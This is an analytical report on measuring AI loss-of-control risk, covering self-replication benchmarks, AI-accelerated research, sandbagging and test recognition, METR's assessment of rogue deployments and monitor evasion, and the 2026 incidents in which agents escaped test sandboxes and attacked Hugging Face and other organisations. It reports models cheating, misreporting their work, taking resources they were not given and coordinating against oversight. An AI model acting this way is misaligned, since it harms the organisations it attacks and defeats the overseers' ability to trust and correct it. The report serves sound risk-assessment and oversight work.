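The AI Security Institute's self-replication scores rose from under 5 to over 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The scores come from 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench. The tasks, all simplified, cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines and staying there. In one task the model must pass financial services' identity checks, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider. In late 2025 the five best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and to keep their access.

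An average across tasks hides this pattern. As an invented example, suppose a model passes the four stages 90, 80, 40 and 30 per cent of the time. Its average is 60 per cent, but its chance of passing all four in a row is only about 9 per cent, so the average looks too alarming if the model gets one try at each stage. With five tries at each stage and unrelated failures, the chance rises to about 77 per cent. Whether a failed attempt ends the run depends on whether anyone notices it, which the benchmark doesn't measure. A regulator should therefore ask for the score at each stage and an estimate of how many failures would go unnoticed.

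The other important ability is AI research. A model that helps to build its successors could subtly damage them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* gives the examples of altering numbers in an experiment and burying inconvenient results. Faster research also leaves people less time to fix the problems they find.

Anthropic estimates what share of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The estimate for August 2026 was 26 per cent, which critics cite against the company in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development put the share at under 1 per cent in February, and noted that the company had used its own models to make the ratings.

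Anthropic also said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). This is compatible with Claude leading 26 per cent of the work. If that share took no time and the other 74 per cent went at the old pace, research would move 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed this way alone, Claude would have to lead half the work and do it instantly. But Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so the 26 per cent is a poor guide to the overall speed.

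METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later measured the results of the research instead, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

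This result is in tension with Anthropic's August statement but doesn't refute it. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.45 times the old rate. If AI accounts for all of the extra 0.9, it has nearly doubled the pace. METR's estimate also includes the months after Anthropic's statement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

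Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full version. This is sensible, because the redacted evidence bears directly on whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

Faster research is weak evidence that any particular model would escape control. It is more useful for deciding how often to repeat other tests. If a test result stayed current for a year at the old pace, it will stay current for about six months at twice that pace.

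### Inclination

One test of honesty measures how often a model claims to have completed an impossible programming task. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), one OpenAI model did so in 10 per cent of samples, its successor in 7 per cent, and the next model, GPT-5.5, in 29 per cent. Anyone who had seen only the first two results might have concluded that OpenAI's models were becoming more honest.

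The results also depend heavily on the task. On one programming task, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts once the task was hard enough. Companies report much lower rates in their own documents, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to models cheating far more when a task is very hard or impossible. A regulator comparing two companies' models should therefore insist on the same tasks at the same difficulty.

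Cheating matters for loss of control because it can lead an agent to take things it was not given. In one test, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular model through an account that had no credit left. It searched online for a free model and used it instead, after noting that the scoring software checked only the output. The incident was trivial, but an agent that needs more computing power to finish a task has the same reason to take it from its own company.

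METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions when a task was hard, in order to finish it or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. An agent that oversteps to finish a task has no reason to continue once the task is over, while one that wants lasting power would have a reason to resist every later correction. The evidence for overstepping to finish tasks is strong, but most of the evidence for power-seeking comes from experiments.

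These experiments study scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list findings that models have rewritten their own instructions to preserve their goals, copied their weights to other servers and deleted the models meant to succeed them. Such an experiment can show that a behaviour is possible, but if researchers design the scenario to provoke the behaviour, the result can't show how often it would occur in ordinary work. METR gave staged demonstrations little weight in its own assessment.

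Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is harder to study because a successful case looks like a lack of ability. The AI Security Institute confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations behind the best, can sandbag subtly when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for unprompted cases and found none in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming.

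When a search of n transcripts finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 2,700 transcripts, that is about 0.11 per cent. This assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only one in five, the upper limit rises to about 0.56 per cent. If models can sandbag without writing down their intention, the search sets no upper limit on the true rate.

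The institute's other experiments suggest that monitors do miss cases. On small models, a detector based on the model's internal activity worked well at every level of difficulty, while one based on the model's output got worse as tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complicated task, both did worse. One possible reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, which a monitor can misclassify as deliberate.

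At least one narrower case was unprompted. 80,000 Hours describes a model that had obtained the answer key to its task and deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal that it had cheated. The model was hiding its cheating rather than an ability, but a model that can reason this way about one suspicious score could do so about others.

#### When a model recognises the test

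In a few of the institute's transcripts, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real tasks, recognises a share q of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers will then record a rate of

r × (1 − q).

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises no tests, testers will record a misbehaviour rate of 10 per cent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 80 per cent of tests, they will record 2 per cent. The company could then report a fivefold improvement even though the new model behaves no better in real use.

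Recognizing that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may attack a computer that it would leave alone if it knew the computer was real. Testers can't adjust every score upwards, because they don't know in advance whether a given score is too low or too high.

Testers can report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and give separate results for the runs in which it did not. In the example, the model misbehaved in 2 per cent of all runs, and all of these were among the 20 per cent without recognition, so the correct rate is 10 per cent. This works only if testers can tell when a model has recognised a test, and models may not always mention it in their written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

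Seemingly minor choices in test design affect the scores even when a model doesn't recognise the test. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's November 2026 warning that results can change with the order of the answer options, or with a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. A small fall in measured dishonesty between two models is therefore poor grounds for relaxing a rule. Records of what agents do in real work are better evidence, since there is no test to recognise.

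### Opportunity inside four companies

Opportunity depends more on the company than on the model. The most thorough public assessment of it is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could be made public, and then wrote the joint report.

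METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The evidence on means included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. To assess opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing whether someone acting in place of an AI model could get past the company's monitoring.

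METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority.

A researcher at Anthropic found that he could defeat the existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic's best internal models were much worse at this. When METR asked them to tell 16 effective strategies for getting past the monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, they scored close to chance. This is reassuring, but the test had only 32 items, so a model that got half of them right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 34 to 66 per cent.

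The protection therefore came partly from the agents' poor judgement, which companies are trying hard to improve for commercial reasons. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

METR acknowledges limits in its arrangement with the companies. Each company could withdraw without the public being told until it approved the use of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked the findings and left. METR also avoided comparing companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. However, the companies could not veto the joint report, which is an improvement on earlier arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written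 for METR, was produced under weaker terms. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic's own argument has a similar structure. In its August report, the company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report for security specialists, points out that the company nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". A company's rating of itself is weak evidence of the level of risk, but a rise in that rating is stronger evidence because the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

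### What the incidents of 2026 add

Earlier attempts to estimate loss-of-control risk had no attempts to count. By the summer of 2026 there were some.

OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a hacking test and then broke into Hugging Face in July. Later investigations found the incident was larger than OpenAI had first reported. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), more than 1,000 agents had escaped such environments over several months. They communicated, divided up roles and passed information to later agents, and some gave up their remaining computing budget to gather information for others.

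METR's August investigation counted about 700 participants in the attack among some 1,200 agents. The agents were influencing each other, and 700 agents that follow one plan are statistically closer to a single observation than to 700. The 58 per cent participation rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of an agent's propensity to attack.

The incident also shows how quickly evidence about opportunity goes out of date. METR's assessment ended in mid-March. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that by late May, OpenAI agents were using an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitating one of its administrators. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* adds that the agents used more than ten other websites. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the July attack to them, so this was not a case of agents that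 nobody could shut down. But they had coordinated on a larger scale and for longer than METR's conclusion about February and March would suggest.

People who studied the incident disagree about how alarming it was. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it unhelpfully treats software as a person. He is right that the word implies rebellion, but METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring software worked. The damage to Hugging Face was the same whatever the agents were trying to do. Cotra's estimate is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the remaining steps to a takeover would be. A regulator should treat it as the judgement of someone with unusual access, not as a measurement.

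#### Faulty tests and model behaviour

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Reuters reports that Meta has also disclosed a breach by its agents.

A faulty set-up can explain how an agent reached a real system without explaining what it did there. The three best-documented cases differ in how much the set-up explains.

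| Test | How agents reached real systems | What the set-up explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They escaped from an isolated environment | Why no safety filters stopped them | Why they broke out and attacked another company |
| Anthropic | A testing partner's faulty environment gave them internet access | The access, and why attacking seemed to be part of the task | Anything they did after seeing signs that the systems were real |
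| AI Security Institute | Testers deliberately gave them internet access | The access, and why no safety filters stopped them | Why they went beyond the scope of the test |

Anthropic's cases are the weakest evidence of inclination. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. An agent that attacks what it has been told is a practice target is following instructions. But the faulty set-up doesn't excuse everything, because an agent can discover partway through that the target is real. According to Nathan Calvin's criticisms in Mowshowitz's post, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that claim.

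The British case is stronger evidence because the agents' access did not result from a mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes it from the other cases for this reason. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If those 43 runs are among the 122 in which the institute counted ten such cases, the other 79 runs produced only one. That would suggest a real difference between models in the same test under similar conditions.

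Rates from different tests are not directly comparable. The law firm Lowenstein notes that Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate in the British test was roughly one in five, nearly 5,000 times higher. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in test conditions. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, while the British institute gave every agent internet access and a task that encouraged hacking.

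METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would find out which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular features of the model's training, which would require rerunning the models and examining the training data. Rerunning an incident with the fault in the set-up corrected is the most direct way to tell whether the set-up or the model caused the behaviour, and only someone with access to the model can do it.

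### Six warning levels

To combine all this evidence into one judgement, a regulator could use the scale that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published in February 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed the approach from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of an attack in advance and then watch for them. They chose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift from intended behaviour.

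| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production (real use), or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
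| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

The incidents of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. They all happened in tests, which suggests level 1, but they affected real organisations, which level 1 doesn't allow for. The Hugging Face attack did measurable harm and probably involved at least two of the indicators, since the agents acquired resources without permission and coordinated in ways that circumvented human control, which the think tank counts as manipulation. The four items listed for level 4 are separated by semicolons, so it is unclear whether any one is enough or all are necessary. If one is enough, the world reached level 4 in July, but if all four are necessary, it did not, because such incidents are not yet widespread. A legislature would have to specify which reading applies before attaching a duty to level 4.

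Level 3 is the most defensible reading. Agents from more than one developer have exceeded their limits in similar ways, and companies have been able to stop them. This reading treats a test incident as a production incident if it has effects outside the test, which seems right because any harm to people is just as real in either case.

#### Do the levels just measure reporting?

Levels 2 and 3, and the first item in level 4, depend on how many incidents people know about. Suppose 40 incidents occur every year. If companies detect and disclose a tenth of them, the public hears of four. If better monitoring and a new reporting law raise that share to half, the public hears of 20, and the warning level may rise even though nothing has become more dangerous.

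Some of the apparent surge in 2026 reflects when companies looked for incidents and disclosed them. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Lowenstein rightly says that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January but came to light only in August. A chart by date of disclosure would put all of these cases in the summer, so an index should use the date each incident occurred.

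Anthropic's search also offers a small test of the objection that incident counts mainly reflect search effort. If they did, the count should have kept rising as the company searched more. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

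Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from two searches. If the first search finds 3 incidents, the second finds 4, and 3 appear in both, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3, or 4, which would mean that Anthropic has found all of its serious incidents of this kind. But the method assumes that the searches are independent. AI agents did the searching in the first and Claude did much of the reviewing in the second, so both could have missed the same incident for the same reason.

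The objection is therefore partly correct. More searching raised Anthropic's count by a third, but further searching after that did not raise it again. Nobody has published a comparable search for the other companies, and Reuters suggests that the full extent of the OpenAI incidents may still be unknown.

The warning level can also fall as the danger rises, because companies will detect fewer incidents if agents get better at hiding what they do. Companies can check for this by planting invented incidents in their records and measuring what share their monitors flag. A company that reports ten incidents and detects 80 per cent of the planted ones has probably had about 12 or 13, while one that reports five and detects 10 per cent has probably had about 50. These estimates are too low if real incidents are harder to spot than planted ones, but they are much better than comparing the reported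 counts alone.

The remaining items in level 4 depend less on reporting, because a single well-investigated case can show concealment, harm or several indicators at once. They would be a better basis for a rule than the words "multiple" and "widespread".

#### Degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, classifies events by their consequences instead. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how difficult it is to stop the harm. From these they derived three degrees:

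- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the economic damage that the US government uses to define a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

On the available evidence, every incident of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, was a deviation, the lowest of Apollo's degrees. The same events reach level 3 of 5 on the think tank's scale. The two ratings are compatible because the think tank's scale measures how established a pattern of behaviour is, while Apollo's measures how much damage it has done. A regulator needs the think tank's scale for early warning, since a near miss may do no damage. Apollo's scale helps avoid treating each near miss as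 a catastrophe, which Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf".

Legal definitions can make this confusion worse. Stix and colleagues quote an American bill whose definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system operating beyond its intended scope or breaking its operators' rules. The British test alone produced several such scenarios. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, and no known incident meets that definition. Readers therefore need to know which definition a writer is using to interpret a claim that a loss of control has occurred, or has never occurred.

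### From findings to measures

On their own, test scores such as those for self-replication and honesty justify little beyond more measurement. The most useful additions would be results for each stage of replication and how often models recognise that they are being tested.

The case for disclosure and audit is already strong, because outsiders learned of several incidents late and still can't see the best evidence on research speed. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, describes agents working so fast and in such numbers that detailed human supervision is often impossible. He urges companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. California's SB 53 already includes loss of control among the incidents developers must report. A monitoring report built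 on such disclosures should give the number of runs searched and the share of planted incidents detected, so that readers can judge whether a rise in reported incidents reflects more incidents or better reporting.

To require safeguards, a regulator needs evidence that agents get past existing controls outside a staged experiment. The attack on Hugging Face provides that evidence, and METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible suggests that the weakness is not confined to OpenAI. Suitable requirements include isolating dangerous tests more strongly, limiting agents to the permissions a task needs, and monitoring them with a measured detection rate. Stix and colleagues recommend concentrating on where companies use AI systems and what they let those systems do, because the systems' abilities and inclinations are still poorly understood. These safeguards help whether the set-up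 or the model was to blame, so a regulator does not have to settle which one was.

Limits on release reduce the risk of loss of control less than they reduce the risk of biological misuse. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and a ban on selling it would not have stopped it from running inside OpenAI. The equivalent measure for loss of control is a limit on internal use. A short limit while investigators look into a serious incident is easy to reverse and needs little more evidence than the incident itself. A lasting limit would need a finding that agents could keep a rogue deployment going against an active search, or that a company's monitors miss most planted incidents. METR's finding for March was evidence against the first condition, so the case for a lasting limit now depends on more recent assessments.

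A halt to training could prevent harm that limits on release would not, because agents can escape while a company is still developing them. Proving this danger would require evidence that agents seek lasting power outside artificial scenarios, that they can survive a determined attempt to shut them down, and that the controls at the companies where they work don't stop them. The published evidence does not come close to this. But a regulator can't reasonably wait for all of it, since agents that had shown they could survive a shutdown attempt might make a halt impossible to enforce. A regulator should be able to order a temporary halt when a developer can no longer show that it could shut down its agents if they resisted, or that its monitors would detect them in time.

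## Telling a real change from noise in benchmark trends

Regulators need to know how fast models are improving as well as what they can do today, because the rate of improvement determines how early a trigger has to be and how long a test result stays current. Analysts estimate this rate by comparing the benchmark scores of successive models. Their estimate can change even when the rate itself hasn't, for example because they chose a different starting year, changed the software around the model or tested more models.

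### The starting year

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR's measurements of time horizon. METR paid skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, timed them, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects it to have a 50 per cent chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can handle, not how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

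To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of tasks. The best models' horizons had grown exponentially, but the doubling time depended on where the trend started. Suppose a rule applies to any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours, an ordinary working week. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, so reaching 40 hours would require a 7.5-fold increase, or 2.9 doublings.

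| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 40 hours in |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | June 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 |
| 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 |

These dates are ten months apart, even though the trends share most of their data. A longer window provides more data, but includes many models from a time when companies built them differently. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR suggested in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but had only six data points.

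A trend fitted over a long window can hide a dangerous acceleration. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts for 2026 that already felt much too conservative a month after publication. The long-run trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Another METR researcher, a main author of the original study, wrote in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months, but warned in the same post that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

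Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days after Opus 4.5, shows why that warning matters. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the 196-day trend predicts 6.9 hours for Opus 4.6, and the 89-day trend predicts 9.4 hours. METR's first measurement was 12 hours, which appears to favour the faster trend. In a technical note published in March, METR (2026) recalculated the figure without the tasks whose details are public and got 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the 196-day trend's prediction. The same change moved most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10 per cent.

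Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. So both figures may be sound, and a few tasks could still have reversed a regulator's conclusion about the trend.

#### The interval and the correction

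The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. On the 131-day trend, the low end would put the 40-hour date in April 2027 and the high end in July 2026. Combining the ends of the interval with the fastest and slowest trends widens the range to between April 2026 and December 2027. These combinations are extreme, but a legislature that wrote a single date into law would ignore most of this range.

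In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction delays the date when the trend reaches 40 hours by only about a third of a doubling time, or four to nine weeks. The choice of starting year matters much more because it affects the estimated growth rate, and an error in that rate compounds with every doubling.

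#### Too few long tasks

METR's January set of 228 tasks included 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have trained its model on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to.

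METR's tasks all take 30 hours or less, so it can calculate a 40-hour horizon only by extending the curve beyond its data. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the 40-hour rule had been in force in August, when the fastest trend reached the threshold, METR could not have used these tasks to tell whether any model had crossed it.

Extending the curve can produce odd results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures make the curve shallower. A shallower curve predicts more success on very long tasks, where there is little data to check the prediction. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried gave lower horizons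 for recent models, by up to 35 per cent, so near the top of the test these errors are more likely to overstate ability than understate it.

A new set of tasks can also change the trend without any change in the models. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made progress between the same models look faster. METR considers the new set better overall, and it probably is, but an old estimate for GPT-4 isn't comparable with a new one for GPT-5 because they are based on different sets of tasks.

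#### The latest figures

The fitted trends have changed little with later models. Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 gives doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. METR's tracker had no new entries between 8 May and the start of September, and METR says the tracker should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models. A flat stretch on the chart may therefore reflect a lack of new entries rather than slower progress.

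On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

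This gap matters because a computer can score most of the tasks behind the trend, while much real work has no such scoring. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

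OpenAI's figures support him on the level of ability. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those taking four to eight. That implies a 50 per cent horizon in real work of roughly two or three hours, well below the best benchmark results.

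Naam's claim about growth is less well supported. In March, the same success rates were 23 and 13 per cent, so both had at least doubled. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they hand over harder tasks each month, the success rate will understate progress. A regulator can use the workplace figures to check how much of the agents' ability carries over to real work, but they are not yet a better measure of the trend.

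### One model, several scores

Even a good trend line needs one score for each model, and testers can get very different scores from the same model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

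| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In an invented example, a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, cheats five times and fails twice. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if the tester discards the five attempts that involved cheating. Discarding attempts can also leave a task with no data, as happened with several of the most informative long tasks when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

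METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This stops a model from getting credit for work it hasn't done, but it can hide dangerous ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. If each new model cheats more than the last, measured horizons could stay flat while ability grows. Counting cheating as success can overstate ability, since finding an answer key to a 40-hour task may take only a few minutes. When the gap between the two figures is as large as this one, the test can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold that lies between them.

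METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. This is a reasonable way to assess one model when its test has failed, but a poor way to look for a change in the trend, because a model assumed to be on the trend cannot be evidence of a departure from it.

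#### The tools around the model

Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show how much the set-up matters even without cheating. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how efficiently models learn new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9 per cent with a "Provider Adapter" that rival developers could not use. Anyone who compared an older model's neutral score with Astra's 99.9 would mistake a gain of about 37 points from the set-up for an improvement in the model.

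A tester should use the same set-up for every model when checking whether models are improving, but the best available set-up when judging how dangerous a model could be, since a capable attacker would use it. A basic set-up can greatly understate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute found that the best outside tools raised average success on SWE-bench, a software-engineering benchmark, by almost 40 per cent in late 2024. Historically, even the strongest new models with only basic tools had not matched the best agents built on the previous generation. In the institute's most recent tests the gap appeared to be closing, though it could not tell whether tools had become less important or the benchmark was saturating.

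Differences in set-up also arise by accident. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran the same tasks in both the old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of this may be chance, but METR found statistically significant differences in task scores for two of the five models it compared. A tester who changes software should therefore run some older models in the new software to show how much of a rise came from the switch.

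Test results also depend on how long testers have with a model. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its capability tests and used five tasks. If testers had ten weeks with the next model, they would probably find better ways to use it, and some of the apparent improvement would come from their methods. Models that recognise a test can distort the comparison further.

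#### Faulty questions

Some benchmark questions have wrong answers or broken scoring. In its January revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because their instructions were confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

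OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in a widely used version of SWE-bench, choosing ones that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only 84 per cent, and scores would level off there even if models kept improving.

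Such faulty questions make models look less capable than they are, but leaked questions have the opposite effect. The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that had seen them could score above 84 per cent by reproducing whatever the faulty tests required. Because both errors affected the same benchmark, adding a fixed number of points would not correct its scores. Auditors should first check the questions that the best models still fail, since a few faulty ones among them can determine whether progress seems to have stopped.

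### Speed measured between two models

A regulator may want to know whether progress itself has accelerated, especially if AI could be speeding up its own development. Anterola and colleagues propose a rule for this. They take an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculate

rate = (new model's score − older model's score) / time between their releases.

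A company crosses the threshold if its rate of improvement between two models is at least five times its normal rate over a period of at least three months. Both models must have set a company record when they came out. If the previous record-holder came out less than three months before the new model, the calculation uses an earlier record-holder. The normal rate comes from a fixed period in the past. If analysts kept updating it, steady acceleration would raise the normal rate along with the new rate, and a company might never cross the threshold however fast it was improving.

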